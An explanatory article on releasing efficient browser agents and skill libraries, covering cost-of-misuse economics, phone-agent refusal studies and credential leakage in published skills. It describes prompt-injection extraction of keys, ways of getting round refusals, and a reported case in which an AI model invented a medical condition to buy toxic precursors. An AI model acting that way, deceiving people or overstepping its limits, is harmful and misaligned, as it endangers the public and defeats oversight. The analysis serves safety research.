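# Releasing efficient computer-use agents responsibly: what to withhold, and whether readable skill libraries are easier to audit

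## Browser agents, traces and stored skills

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software through the screen, mouse and keyboard, and a browser agent does this in a web browser. A user describes a task in plain language, such as comparing prices or filling in a form, and a language model chooses the clicks. Each click costs money because the model must process the page again before choosing the next one. Several research groups have therefore built agents that save procedures that worked on one task in a library and reuse them on later tasks.

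Efficient agents also make it less expensive to flood a forum or scrape a shop, so teams that publish such work have to decide how much to release. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) describe a browser agent with a readable skill library in *PANDO*. They released benchmark code and anonymized records of the agent's runs, but withheld credentials, the private states of websites and any record of an agent getting past a policy. They also argued that their library is easier to audit than "an opaque vector store of latent tools". Judging the release decision and the auditing claim requires some knowledge of what these records and libraries contain.

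### One errand, step by step

Li and colleagues use the task of finding the cheapest electric guitar under $500 on a classifieds site as their worked example. The task comes from *VisualWebArena* (2024), a benchmark by Koh, Lo and colleagues with 910 web tasks on sites they host themselves. The classifieds site has 65,955 listings, but the items aren't really for sale.

The model receives a view of the page and returns an instruction, which ordinary software carries out in the browser. OpenAI's *Computer use* documentation describes the cycle in five steps: the developer sends the task, inspects the call that the model returns, runs the actions in that call in order, captures the updated screen and sends it back, and repeats until the model returns no more calls. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* documentation calls this repetition the "agent loop". In Google's *Computer use* guide, the software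 runs an action only if it is allowed or the user confirms it, and otherwise halts. Whoever runs the software controls that check, so anyone who has the code can remove it.

In the setup of Koh and colleagues, the agent can observe a page as its underlying code, an accessibility tree (a simplified outline of the page for assistive technology such as screen readers), a plain screenshot, or a screenshot with a numbered box around everything clickable. The agent then picks one of twelve actions, such as clicking an element, typing text, scrolling, opening an address or stopping with an answer.

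PANDO's planning model split the guitar search into three subgoals: filter to prices between 0 and 500, sort by price ascending, and read the first result. The library held no matching skill, so a cheaper model chose each of the four actions. These might have been typing 500 into the maximum-price box, pressing search, opening the sort menu and choosing "lowest first". A checking component runs after every third action and after errors. It compares the page's address, code and screenshot over time to see whether the agent has made progress on the subgoal.

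The step-by-step record of all this is the trace, which many papers call a trajectory. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) defines it as a sequence of observations, reasons and actions, and *VeriCUA* (2026) works with records that list the agent's thought, its action, the page address and links to the screenshot and accessibility tree for each step. Li and colleagues add a log of costs. One step of the guitar run could look like this (the values are made up):

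| Part of the record | Content at the third step |
|---|---|
| Page address | results for guitars, maximum price 500 |
| Page content | a screenshot, and an outline of every button, field and listing |
| Model's reasoning | the listings are out of price order, so open the sort menu |
| Action | click on element 31 |
| Result | the sort menu is open |
| Accounting | model, tokens read and written, time taken, skill used (none) |

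Most of that is dull, but on a real marketplace with a user logged in, the same screenshot would show an account name and perhaps a list of messages. This field calls such data private site state, a term that also covers cookies and the session tokens that keep a user logged in. Typed text is a less obvious problem. The benchmark's typing command includes the text itself, so an agent that types a password also writes it into its action record, and deleting the screenshots would not remove it.

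### From a trace to a skill

After the guitar run succeeded, PANDO's learning component split the trace into segments and proposed a routine for sorting by price, lowest first. Sorting highest first differs by only one setting, so the library stored both as a single routine with a direction parameter. Forty-four tasks later, a user asked for the most expensive motorcycle. PANDO reused the routine and finished the job with one skill call and two ordinary actions, instead of the six actions it would otherwise have needed.

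A run can succeed by luck, and a routine copied from it may then be useless. The system in *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks* (Wang, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) therefore tests routines before storing them. It drops the steps that caused errors, shortens the model's reasoning to a sentence per step and asks a model to write one or more small programs from what remains. It then replays the task with those programs in place of the original clicks, leaving out the closing steps of the old run so that the replay can't pass by repeating the known answer. A program enters the library only if the replay solves the task, uses the new program and changes the page with each call to it. Only 15.6% of attempts produced programs that passed, whereas a comparison system that wrote untested text advice added something 31.4% of the time.

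The programs keep some literal values from the run, such as the names of particular links. One text entry that Wang and colleagues examined was still about gaming accessories, although its steps would have worked for any product. An account number or password in a trace could be copied into a skill in the same way.

Stored skills come in four main forms, including text advice, rules and programs, and the guitar task could produce any of the four. Text advice is the simplest. An example is "for the cheapest item, sort by price before opening a listing", which the model reads but may not act on. A rule is narrower because it applies only when a stated pattern occurs. For example, when the agent has clicked the same element twice and the page has not changed, one of PANDO's rules adds an instruction to the prompt to stop and try another way. A program, or routine, carries out its steps by itself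 once the agent calls it with values such as "price, ascending".

These three can be combined. *Agent Skills for Large Language Models* (Xu and Yan, 2026) describes the now common SKILL.md package, a folder with written instructions and optional scripts. In *WebXSkill* (2026), the same kind of skill can either run automatically or serve as step-by-step guidance.

The fourth form, the latent skill, exists only as numbers. *LatentSkill* (2026) converts a written skill into an adapter, a small block of extra weights that changes a language model's behavior, so the text no longer has to be in the prompt. On ALFWorld, a text-based household game, the success rate in familiar settings was 74.3% with adapters, compared with 52.9% with the same skills as text. The adapters also cut prompt tokens by about 64% across the game's two test sets. Li and colleagues built a readable library to save tokens,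 but developers with the same goal can also end up with an unreadable one. *LatentSkill* counts reduced exposure of the text as an advantage, since a written skill can reveal a company's procedures.

### Embeddings and vector stores

A library needs a way to find the right entry. It can match words or compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts or images so that similar items lie close together.

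In a toy example, each entry gets two numbers, the first for how much it concerns prices and the second for how much it concerns user accounts. "Sort listings by price, lowest first" gets (0.9, 0.1), and "change the account password" gets (0.1, 0.9). A user's request for a guitar that "won't break the bank" gets (0.8, 0.2). The straight-line distance from the request is 0.14 to the sorting skill and 0.99 to the password skill, so the search returns the sorting skill. A search that relied on the words "price" or "cheapest" would have missed the sorting skill, because the request contains neither.

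Now someone adds a third entry, "report a listing whose price looks too low", at (0.8, 0.25). It is 0.05 from the request, so it ranks first. The sorting skill no longer comes up for this request, although nobody has edited it. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, few of which have a meaning anyone can name, so this displacement is much harder to predict.

A vector store is a database that retrieves entries by the closeness of their embeddings, and it may or may not keep the readable text alongside them. The phrase "opaque vector store of latent tools" therefore conflates how the system finds an entry with whether a person can read it. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes agents' stored memories as logs of past events retrieved by similarity, and such logs can be fully readable. *Skill-to-LoRA* (2026), by contrast, trains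 one adapter per skill and selects it by the skill's identifier, so the lookup is exact but the content is unreadable.

### What a team can publish

| Artifact | What it lets a stranger do |
|---|---|
| Paper | understand the method and rebuild it with some effort |
| Code | run the agent on other sites and delete its checks |
| Prompts | copy the agent's working instructions into another agent |
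| Traces | retrace each step, see the recorded pages, train another model |
| Skill library | skip the learning period and start with working routines |
| Model weights | run and retrain the model privately, with no provider to refuse |
| Hosted demo | use the agent under its operator's rules, until the operator closes it |

Of these, the team keeps control of only the hosted demo. Copies of everything else can remain in circulation even if the team changes its mind, and other people find uses that the publishers may not have anticipated. For example, *LatentSkill* trained its converter on about 171,000 skill documents from GitHub, most of them presumably written for agents to read, and 737 traces that another research group had released. Traces can also be a project's main product. *WebChain* (2026) offers 31,725 recordings of people using real websites, with a full snapshot of the page's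 code before and after each action.

Almost everything in the table is dual use, meaning that it can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. The guitar routine can help a student on a budget or a reseller who buys up every bargain within a minute of its posting. A clearer example is the forum-posting skill printed in *SKILL-DISCO* (2026), which opens the submission form on a copy of Reddit, fills in the title and text, selects a forum and submits the post. The same program could post one question or a thousand advertisements. Whether it does harm depends on who runs it, how often and on which site, and none of that appears in the code, so a reviewer can find a password in a skill library far more reliably than a harmful purpose.

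### Reading, predicting and removing

People who call a skill library auditable may mean any of three things, and a library can do well on one and badly on another.

A person can read a skill stored as text, rules or a program by opening the file, but reading a latent skill is an open research problem. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026), a survey by PANDO's first author, classes adapters as impossible to audit as text. *From LoRA to Language* (Swadha, Shekar and colleagues, 2026) tried to reconstruct the original document from the adapter. The best method that inspected only the weights recovered 22% of the key instructions. Running the adapter inside its model recovered 39–44% when training had stored the document's text in the adapter, but 1–2% when the adapter was trained only on behaviour, which the researchers consider the usual case in practice. Watching behaviour directly worked better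 for the narrower task of identifying an arbitrary habit that the researchers had planted in an adapter. An agent that compared the model's play with and without the adapter named the habit correctly in 10 of 12 sessions.

To predict what an entry will do, a reviewer must know when it will be used and what will happen then. Readable text gives only limited help with this. Xu and Yan explain that in a SKILL.md package, the model always sees the name and a short description, but loads the body only when a request seems to match. Reading the body therefore shows a reviewer what the agent will read once the skill is triggered, but whether it is triggered depends on how the model judges a sentence or two. Xu and Yan also report that selection accuracy drops sharply beyond a critical number of skills. PANDO removes part of this uncertainty by matching keywords literally. Even then, the model may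 ignore what it reads. When Swadha and colleagues gave a small model a skill that explicitly stated one of their planted habits, the model followed it in 3% of games. For a second habit, the figure was 19%. If the entry is a program, the uncertainty comes from the website instead, because a redesign can break the program even if its code is unchanged.

Removing an entry so that the agent can no longer use it does not require reading it. The adapters in *LatentSkill* detach from the model, and setting their strength to zero restores the original behaviour exactly. A skill that further training has fused into the model's own weights cannot be switched off this way. Deleting a readable file is even easier, but the agent can meet the same task again and relearn the routine from the new trace, and anyone who downloaded the library still has the old copy. A blacklist, or denylist, bars the agent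 from using a skill or learning it again. It covers downloaded copies only if the team also distributes the list to users and their software checks it.

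## PANDO: what a cheaper browser agent does to the cost of misuse

Li and colleagues ran PANDO on all 910 VisualWebArena tasks, and it completed 58.3% of them at an average cost of 8.5 cents per task. They compared it with two strong agents from other groups, SGV and WALT, and with a simpler baseline. SGV adds a checker to a browser agent. One call to a model describes how tasks of this kind usually go, and a second call judges the finished run against that description. WALT explores each website in advance and builds tools for it, so part of its cost comes before the test starts. The baseline gives GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, screenshots with numbered boxes.

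| Agent | Tasks completed | Tokens per task | Cost per task | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PANDO | 58.3% | 115,000 | $0.085 | $0.146 |
| SGV | 54.0% | 275,000 | $0.371 | $0.687 |
| WALT | 45.2% | 294,000 | $0.592 | $1.310 |
| GPT-5.2 with numbered boxes | 31.6% | 290,000 | $0.318 | $1.006 |

Providers charge for a model by the token, which is a fragment of text or image. The last column divides the cost per task by the success rate, so it includes the money spent on failed runs. WALT's row comes from a rerun by Li and colleagues. WALT's developers reported 52.9% success, which would be $1.12 per success at the same cost per task. People complete 88.7% of the tasks.

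Speed also matters for misuse, because moderators have less time to react to a fast campaign. Sixteen copies of PANDO working in parallel from one shared library finished the benchmark in 3.1 hours instead of 48.2, with almost the same success rate (58.1%).

### How firm the figures are

PANDO's lead in success rate is less certain than it looks. Li and colleagues put the 95% range for its score at 56.7% to 59.9%, but the standard formula for 910 pass-or-fail results gives a range twice as wide, 55.1% to 61.5%. The agents also used different models. PANDO planned with Claude Opus 4.6 and clicked with GPT-5.2, whereas SGV ran on the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash. On a 300-task subset, PANDO scored 50.3% with Gemini as its planner, and SGV scored 53.4%.

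A bigger problem with the dollar figures is that they use lower prices than Anthropic lists. Li and colleagues priced Opus 4.6 at $15 per million output tokens and $0.38 per million cached input tokens (text the provider has recently processed and can reuse). Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* (2026) lists $25 and $0.50 for May 2026, a month after the prices in the paper. If the whole bill rose by two-thirds, as the output price does, PANDO would cost 14 cents per task attempted and 24 cents per success.

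SGV's cost, on the other hand, looks too high. At $0.40 per million tokens, the higher of the two prices that Li and colleagues list for its model, 275,000 tokens cost 11 cents, not 37. Either the price or the total is wrong. If the price is right, a success with SGV costs about 20 cents, and PANDO may have no cost advantage over it. PANDO's advantage over WALT is more certain. The prices for WALT's model match Anthropic's list, and even at 24 cents, PANDO costs less than a fifth of WALT's $1.31.

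### Where the savings come from

Li and colleagues switched on PANDO's parts one at a time and recorded the cost after each. They began with a numbered-box agent that cost 25.8 cents per task and completed 33.2% of tasks. Adding rules, ready-made routines and routines learned from earlier runs raised the cost to 31.2 cents per task, because a larger library makes the prompt longer. The success rate also rose to 47.4%, so the cost per success fell from 78 to 66 cents.

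The cost per task then dropped to 12.8 cents through three measures that have little to do with skills. PANDO uses the expensive model only for planning and checking, shrinks screenshots, and puts the unchanging part of each prompt first so the provider can reuse its earlier processing and charge less for it. Merging opposite routines and dropping unreliable ones brought the cost down to 8.5 cents.

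A separate test on 300 tasks counted tokens instead of dollars, and there the library accounted for more of the reduction. The skill-related parts cut usage from 223,000 to 147,000 tokens per task, and the other three measures reduced it to 117,000.

Other work also suggests that skill reuse alone saves a moderate amount. *Beyond Domains* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that carries skills from one website to another by matching page layouts. Its model chose 8–10% fewer actions than the models in earlier skill-based agents. Compared with an agent that had no library, it chose 17% fewer on one of the two benchmarks (5.4 actions per successful run instead of 6.5).

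This limits what a team could achieve by holding back a skill library. Anyone can send easy steps to a cheaper model or shrink a screenshot, and model providers offer the caching discount to all their customers. Prices also fall without efficiency research. Anthropic's price list has Opus 4.1 at $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, and its successor Opus 4.5 at $5 and $25. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.8* page now gives $4 and $20 for the newer Opus 5.5. The price per token fell by almost three-quarters over those versions, even for an abuser who had never heard of PANDO.

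### What the team released and withheld

Li and colleagues discuss responsible release in three sentences of an appendix. They write that more efficient agents reduce delay and cost but also "lower the barrier for undesirable browser automation", so they withhold credentials, private site states and traces of an agent getting past a policy. They add that people can review, disable or blacklist any entry in the skill library.

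Withholding these items doesn't address the risk that PANDO describes. Leaving out credentials and private site states protects the people whose accounts appear in the data, and leaving out policy-bypassing traces avoids giving strangers a worked example of how to get around a restriction. Neither makes the agent more expensive to run. The team publishes the code, the prompts and the description of the method, which contain everything that makes automation cheaper.

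The team probably also gave up little by making these exclusions. No real customer has an account on VisualWebArena's self-hosted sites, so the experiment can't have produced much private site state. The credentials were presumably test logins and the team's own keys for paid models. A team that recorded its agent on live shopping or banking sites would face a much harder choice about the same three exclusions.

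The paper is also unclear about exactly what the release contains. Its conclusion mentions benchmark code, metric trackers, prompt templates and anonymized traces. The appendix adds the skill library's file formats, and a checklist at the end includes a commitment to release "the PANDO framework" itself. None of these lists clearly includes the routines PANDO had learned by the end of the run.

That omission would matter to someone starting from nothing. PANDO completed 50.5% of its first 100 tasks at 143,000 tokens per task, and 61.0% of its last 310 at 103,000 tokens per task. A finished library would let a newcomer skip the less efficient early stage. However, PANDO learns its routines from successful traces, and the team releases traces, so a newcomer could rebuild much of the library from those.

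The checklist comes from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference that asks authors about ethics and reproducibility. One question is whether the paper describes safeguards for releasing data or models "that have a high risk for misuse". Li and colleagues answered "N/A", explaining that they release no model weights, no scraped private data and no logs containing credentials. This is defensible on a narrow reading, since the question names data and models and PANDO is mostly software around other companies' models. But the appendix says that the software lowers the barrier to unwanted automation, and neither the checklist answer nor the appendix limits who may run it or for what.

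### When automated abuse pays

A simple calculation shows how much the lower cost could matter. Suppose an abuser makes *n* attempts at a cost of *c* each. A fraction *p* of them succeed, and each success is worth *V* to the abuser. The campaign costs *nc* and brings in *npV*, so it makes a profit when

*V* > *c* / *p*

The right-hand side is the cost per success. For PANDO it is 0.085 / 0.583, or $0.146.

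To get 10,000 successes, an abuser using PANDO would need about 17,200 attempts and $1,460. The same number of successes would cost $10,060 with GPT-5.2 and numbered boxes, and $13,100 with WALT. WALT's advance exploration adds a one-off cost of about $44, which is negligible at this scale. Sixteen copies of PANDO running at once would finish in about two and a half days, while a single copy would take 38.

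A misleading advertisement that brings in 50 cents loses its author 81 cents when posted with WALT and earns 35 cents when posted with PANDO. An advertisement worth $5 was already profitable with every agent in the comparison, and one worth 5 cents is still unprofitable with all of them. On these figures, PANDO makes misuse newly profitable when each success is worth between 15 cents and about a dollar. Spam and fake reviews could easily fall in that range, but a scam that takes thousands of dollars from each victim was already profitable without saving a dollar in tokens.

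A repetitive misuse campaign might cost less per task than PANDO's benchmark average. Abuse often means doing nearly the same thing thousands of times, and stored routines help most with that kind of work. PANDO's cost per task fell from 16.4 cents at the start of the benchmark to 6.2 cents at the end, as its library grew and more of each prompt came from the cache. At the success rate of the last 310 tasks, the final cost is about 10 cents per success.

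Someone who posts the same message repeatedly on one forum, though, can use an ordinary script, which is even cheaper because it needs no language model and has no cost per token. Browser agents are useful to abusers when pages differ, layouts change, or each message has to fit the conversation around it.

### Costs beyond the model

The calculation assumes that PANDO would do as well at harmful tasks on real sites as it did at harmless tasks on test sites. *SafeArena* (2025) provides some evidence against this. The benchmark pairs each of 250 harmful browser tasks with a similar safe task, across four realistic web environments. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, completed 22.8% of the harmful tasks and 34.4% of the safe ones. If PANDO's success rate fell by the same proportion, it would complete about 39% of harmful tasks, and each success would cost 22 cents instead of 14.6 cents, which is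 still far less than a dollar.

Abuse would be harder on real sites than on VisualWebArena, which has no moderators to delete posts and no security team to ban accounts. On a commercial site, an abuser also pays for accounts, phone numbers to verify them and IP addresses that the site hasn't blocked. If these cost *a* per attempt, the condition for profit becomes *V* > (*c* + *a*) / *p*. The values of *a* below are made up to show how the comparison changes.

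| Cost of 10,000 successes | PANDO | GPT-5.2 with numbered boxes | WALT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model only | $1,460 | $10,060 | $13,100 |
| With $0.20 per attempt for accounts | $4,900 | $16,400 | $17,500 |
| With $1 per attempt for accounts | $18,600 | $41,700 | $35,200 |

WALT costs nine times as much as PANDO when the model is the only expense, but less than twice as much when accounts add a dollar per attempt. Part of the remaining difference comes from PANDO's higher success rate, because every failed attempt uses up part of an account. A website can therefore cancel much of the effect of a cheaper agent by making accounts expensive to create and quick to lose, even after the code is public.

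Refusals also raise the cost of misuse. PANDO as published depends on two companies' hosted models, and either company can train its model to refuse or ban a customer. According to the technology site HackerNoon, Anthropic found in tests that Opus 4.6, PANDO's planning model, refused 88.34% of malicious computer-use requests without added safeguards. If PANDO's success rate fell by the same proportion and refused attempts cost as much as the others, each success would cost about $1.25, eliminating nearly all of the saving compared with WALT.

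This estimate is probably too high. A refused attempt ends early, so it costs less than a full run. The abuser can reword the request or describe a harmful errand as an ordinary one. The Decoder also quotes Anthropic's conclusion that its standard training is "likely less effective in GUI settings", where the model works through a graphical interface rather than in conversation. The abuser can also change models. In the 300-task test, replacing Opus with Gemini as the planner lowered PANDO's success rate by only 4.4 percentage points.

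PANDO's design may weaken refusals in another way. A model can refuse only when the software calls it, and a stored routine carries out several actions without calling a model. Li and colleagues did not test PANDO on harmful tasks, so the size of this effect is unknown.

### Phone agents that rarely refuse

In *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (June 2026), Sun, Chen and colleagues tested how often agents that operate a phone by tapping and typing refuse harmful requests. They drew on six laws and regulations and 34 official sources describing real violations to write 144 misuse tasks, each tied to the rule it would break. They then adapted the tasks to 27 commercial apps, which gave 1,381 variants. All were plain requests, without the tricks people use to get around a model's safety training.

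Harassment and abuse made up 38.1% of the original tasks and included threats, insults and the exposure of private information. False information accounted for 17.5%, and unfair competition, such as fake reviews or mass reports against a rival, for 15.8%. Online fraud made up 11.5%, and illegal or regulated activities, such as buying controlled chemicals, made up 5.4%. The remaining 11.6% was "social polarization", which includes flaunting wealth and arguing against marriage. Many people outside the study's legal setting wouldn't want a model to refuse such tasks, so a refusal rate below 100% isn't always a failure.

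The team used three tests. In the simplest, they gave a model the phone's home screen and one of the 1,381 requests, and recorded whether it refused at once. For the 144-task test, they showed the model a recorded run screen by screen and required it to choose the recorded action every time. In the most realistic test, five agents attempted 50 tasks on a physical phone. A person had to approve each action and blocked the one that would have done the harm, such as the tap that publishes a comment.

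| Model behind the agent | Refused at first step | Refused on the phone | Completed on the phone | Time per task | Model cost per completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-medium | 37.9% | 76% | 6% | 204 s | $2.02 |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 4.4% | 14% | 86% | 320 s | $0.25 |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 7.5% | 20% | 78% | 272 s | $0.05 |
| AutoGLM-Phone (open) | 0% | 0% | 96% | 89 s | no token fee |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B (open) | 0% | 0% | 78% | 58 s | no token fee |

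The last column divides the study's cost per task by the completion rate. The result is probably too high, because every cost per task that Sun and colleagues report is exactly 30 times the cost per step, and runs were limited to 30 steps. The comparison between models is still useful. GPT-5.4-medium cost less per task than Gemini-3.1-Pro, but it refused so often that each completed misuse cost about eight times as much. Refusals can therefore affect an abuser's costs more than token prices do.

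Refusals deter an abuser only if every capable model refuses, and the open models in the study hardly ever did. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a third small open model, also had a refusal rate of 0% in all six categories. The much larger Qwen3.5-Plus refused 2.2% of requests at the first step. GUI-Owl-1.5-8B and UI-TARS-1.5-7B each fit on a single consumer graphics card. At GUI-Owl's speed and completion rate, an abuser with one such card and one phone would complete 10,000 tasks of this kind in about nine days.

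Among the hosted models, refusals depended heavily on how the request sounded. GPT-5.4-medium refused 51.3% of harassment requests and 41.7% of fraud requests at the first step. The corresponding rates were 7.2% and 1.4% for Gemini-3.1-Pro, and 11.5% and 2.8% for Seed-2.0-Pro. An insult is visible in the instruction, whereas a fraud task may only involve sending a message or posting a contact address. Most of the misuse that a cheap browser agent would help with, such as advertising spam and fake reviews, resembles the fraud tasks in this way.

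The models often carried out tasks that they could recognize as harmful. When Sun and colleagues asked whether a task was harmful instead of asking for it to be done, GUI-Owl-1.5-8B identified 68.8% of the misuse tasks and Qwen3.5-Plus identified 93.1%. Providers can add checks that use this ability or a separate model. Asking Seed-2.0-Pro to reflect on its own output raised its refusal rate from 8.3% to 95.1%, but used about 2.7 times as many tokens. A small separate model that read only the user's request flagged all 144 misuse tasks, but also 11.1% of harmless ones. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer can leave out all such checks, and Sun and colleagues exclude that case from their defenses.

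An abuser can also do the work by hand or pay someone to do it. The researchers took an average of 78 seconds per task to do the 50 phone tasks themselves. At an illustrative wage of $2 an hour, that is about 4 cents of labor, which is less than the cost of a success with PANDO and close to the figure for Seed-2.0-Pro. The comparison is rough because the tasks differ from those in VisualWebArena. Still, an agent that is cheaper than another agent may cost more than the cheapest human labor, and abusers who already rely on such labor would mainly gain speed and ease of organization. Small open models are a bigger change, because they cost almost nothing per task and two of the three worked faster than the researchers.

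These results apply only partly to browser agents. The open models in the study were specially trained to use screens, and Li and colleagues did not try PANDO with an open model. Sun and colleagues also point out that a phone agent taps inside an app, so it avoids the technical signals that websites usually use to detect automated browsers. The phone test also counted a task as "completed" when the agent reached the harmful action. The final tap was blocked, so no platform had a chance to delete the post or ban the account.

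In separate trials, the researchers let purchases go through and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to buy a combination of products that could yield a toxic substance. One product needed a prescription. The model invented a medical condition, obtained the prescription from an online doctor and paid for the order, although nobody had told it to deceive anyone. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 had already noted that this earlier model sometimes took risky actions during computer use without asking first. GPT-5.4-medium also didn't refuse in the purchasing trials, although it refused most of the 50 phone tasks.

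A full record of that purchase would be a policy-bypassing trace of the kind that Li and colleagues exclude, even though the user never asked the agent to get around anything. A team therefore has to search its data for such traces and can't rely on its own instructions. Sun and colleagues describe their results but share the evaluation data only with researchers who ask by email and state a legitimate purpose.

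### Attacks in autumn 2026

Benchmarks can show that cheap misuse is possible, but not that it is happening. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises on computer security, has provided some evidence that it is. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported on 24 November that the agency had observed a marked increase in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were using agents built to search for and exploit security weaknesses. The NCSC said these agents worked faster than people, searched more thoroughly and cost little to run at scale.

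The agency attributed the lower cost to widely available attack software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Both open models and resellers are relevant to PANDO. With open models, users can avoid refusals, as in the phone study. Resellers give people access to a hosted model through someone else's account, so a person banned for abuse may return under another name. A plan that relies on model companies to stop the misuse of published agent code has to account for both.

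Developers originally wrote the attack software for red teaming, in which defenders attack their own systems to find weak points, and criminals then took it over. According to the NCSC, the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability and exploited no new weaknesses. Attackers gained speed, persistence and lower costs, and an efficiency paper offers the same gains to everyone who downloads its code.

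The NCSC's account doesn't show that browser agents like PANDO have increased abuse. It concerns break-ins to computer systems, not spam, scraping or fake reviews, and Martin's report doesn't give the number of attacks or the price of one. The increase is also recent. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), published three weeks earlier, reported that experts had not yet seen exploitation rise in step with the number of newly discovered weaknesses. Many things changed in those months, including the models, so nobody can attribute the rise to a single release.

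The NCSC described the attacks as noisy and therefore easy to detect, but warned that future tools might be stealthier. Sixteen browser agents opening the same form on one site all day would presumably be noisy too. An abuser could slow them down or spread them over more accounts, but that would sacrifice some speed and make every attempt more expensive.

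## Leaked credentials in published agent skills

Li and colleagues promised to leave credentials out of PANDO's release, but a team can only leave out the credentials it finds. Chen, Zhang and colleagues searched published skills for passwords, keys and login tokens in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (April 2026). Of the 17,022 skills they sampled, 520 (3.1%) leaked credentials. Attackers wrote 83 of these, and the other 437 leaked credentials because of developers' mistakes.

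### From 17,022 skills to 520

The sample was a random tenth of SkillsMP, a public marketplace with 170,226 skills on 12 February 2026. If the sample is representative, about 5,200 skills on the marketplace leaked credentials.

Chen and colleagues first searched for words such as "token" and for the opening characters of common API keys, the codes that give a program access to an online service. This left 8,679 skills. They then searched the written instructions for a credential word close to a verb such as "send" or "log", and for wording that resembled known tricks for manipulating a model or its user. They also checked whether the code passed a credential straight into a command that prints it, saves it or sends it over the network. These checks left 3,156 skills.

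The team then ran these skills with Anthropic's coding agent in an isolated environment stocked with fake credentials. Each skill's fake credentials carried a unique marker, so the team could trace a leak to that skill. The agent did each skill's advertised task three times, and three more times with a hostile instruction planted in the material it read, such as a web page telling it to output the API key. The team found suspicious behavior in 1,427 skills. Three of the researchers reviewed all of them by hand and cleared 907, because those skills had declared that they would send a credential and needed to do so.

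The true rate may be higher than 3.1% because the code analysis lost track of a secret once the program copied it to another variable, and each test run ended after two minutes.

### Ten leakage patterns

The 520 skills contained 1,708 separate issues, which Chen and colleagues sorted into ten patterns. Developers caused the first four in the table by accident, and attackers built the other six into malicious skills.

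| Pattern | Typical case | Issues |
|---|---|---|
| Information exposure | a program prints a login token while it runs | 1,007 |
| Hardcoded credentials | a developer writes a key into the code | 249 |
| Insecure storage | a program passes a password on the command line | 110 |
| Artifact leakage | a private key stays behind in a temporary file | 5 |
| Remote exploitation | a hidden script gives an attacker control | 176 |
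| Defense evasion | encoded text hides the harmful code | 116 |
| Credential compromise | a skill steals keys or tricks the user into typing them | 28 |
| Data exfiltration | a skill records keystrokes or sends data out | 12 |
| Resource hijacking | a skill mines cryptocurrency | 4 |
| Persistence | a skill keeps an attacker's access open | 1 |

Information exposure mostly comes from debug logging. A developer prints a value, such as a login token, to check that the program works, then forgets to remove that line. In ordinary software, the output appears in a terminal on the developer's computer. But an agent needs a program's output to know what happened, so the surrounding software copies whatever the program prints into the model's context. Anyone who can influence the conversation can then ask for the token. One skill for Google's office software printed two account tokens this way. In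 a test, the researchers extracted them with an instruction hidden in content that the agent read.

Debug logging accounts for 73.5% of the accidental issues (1,007 of 1,371), or 59% of all issues when those in malicious skills are included. It affected 352 of the 437 skills with accidental issues.

Hardcoded credentials appeared in 107 skills. In one web-scraping skill, the developer had set a personal session cookie as the default for every request, so everyone who installed the skill browsed as that developer. Web scraping, the category closest to what browser agents do, had the most leaking skills, with 89 of the 520. About 72% of the hardcoded cases showed signs of AI-assisted programming, such as a mention of Copilot or Claude in the project's history. Chen and colleagues blame coding assistants for spreading the practice of hardcoding credentials, but they don't report how many of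 the clean skills show the same signs.

### Why a reviewer needs both the text and the code

In 397 of the 520 skills (76.3%), the leak came from the instructions and the code together. For example, the instructions might tell the agent to hand over the user's API key, while the code forwards it to an address that the instructions don't mention. Each half looks normal by itself because legitimate skills also request and send keys. Chen and colleagues count a transfer as a leak only if the skill neither declares it nor needs it for its stated purpose, so a reviewer has to know that purpose before judging the code.

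The filtering numbers don't support the researchers' claim that neither the text nor the code alone reveals these cases. Only 111 of the 3,156 candidates had looked suspicious in both, so at least 286 of the 397 combined cases must have reached the later stages because of just one, usually the code. A code scanner can apparently find most of the suspicious cases, and a person can then work out which ones are really leaking by reading the description, which is possible only if the skill is readable.

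### How easily someone could use the leaks

In tests by Chen and colleagues, 466 of the 520 skills (89.6%) leaked a credential while running. They call 89.6% of the leaked credentials immediately exploitable, but the figure is a share of skills. The tests used fake keys, so it also doesn't show how many real keys still worked.

The share is high because many skills run on the user's computer with the user's permissions, so they can read the same settings files as the user, including those that hold keys. An attacker doesn't need administrator rights if the skill has already fetched and printed the key.

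The paper describes these leaks as happening during normal execution, which makes them sound more routine than they were. For 237 of the 520 skills, the credential appeared in at most one of the three ordinary runs, and the skill counted as leaky because of the runs with a planted instruction. Planted instructions are still a realistic threat to browser agents, which regularly read pages written by strangers.

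In the other 54 skills, the credential was in the files but never appeared during a run. These skills are hardly safer, since anyone who opened the right file could copy the credential.

### Copies that survive a fix

Many developers share skills through GitHub, where anyone can make a fork, a separate copy of a project under their own account. Deleting a key from the original project doesn't remove it from the forks. After Chen and colleagues reported the leaks, developers removed most of the hardcoded credentials. The paper gives the number of repositories as 107, but it also gives a rate of 91.6%, which would be 98. The same credentials remained in more than 50 forks.

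GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* lists other places where deleted data can survive, including pull requests (proposals to merge a change), cached views of old versions, and copies on other people's computers. A project's owner can't delete data from other people's copies.

The owner must therefore revoke the credential by asking the service that issued it to stop accepting it. This makes every copy useless, including those the owner doesn't know about. Nobody can revoke a home address or a diagnosis, so a team that publishes traces needs to be stricter with private facts than with passwords.

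### Why a session cookie can be worth as much as a password

A website usually asks for a password once per visit. As MDN's *Session management* explains, the server then creates a session ID, which the browser stores and sends back with each request. Websites commonly keep this ID in a cookie. Someone who steals the cookie can act as the user without logging in or passing any second check, such as a code sent to a phone, because the user has already done both. A stolen cookie stops working sooner than a stolen password, since sessions expire and logging out normally ends them.

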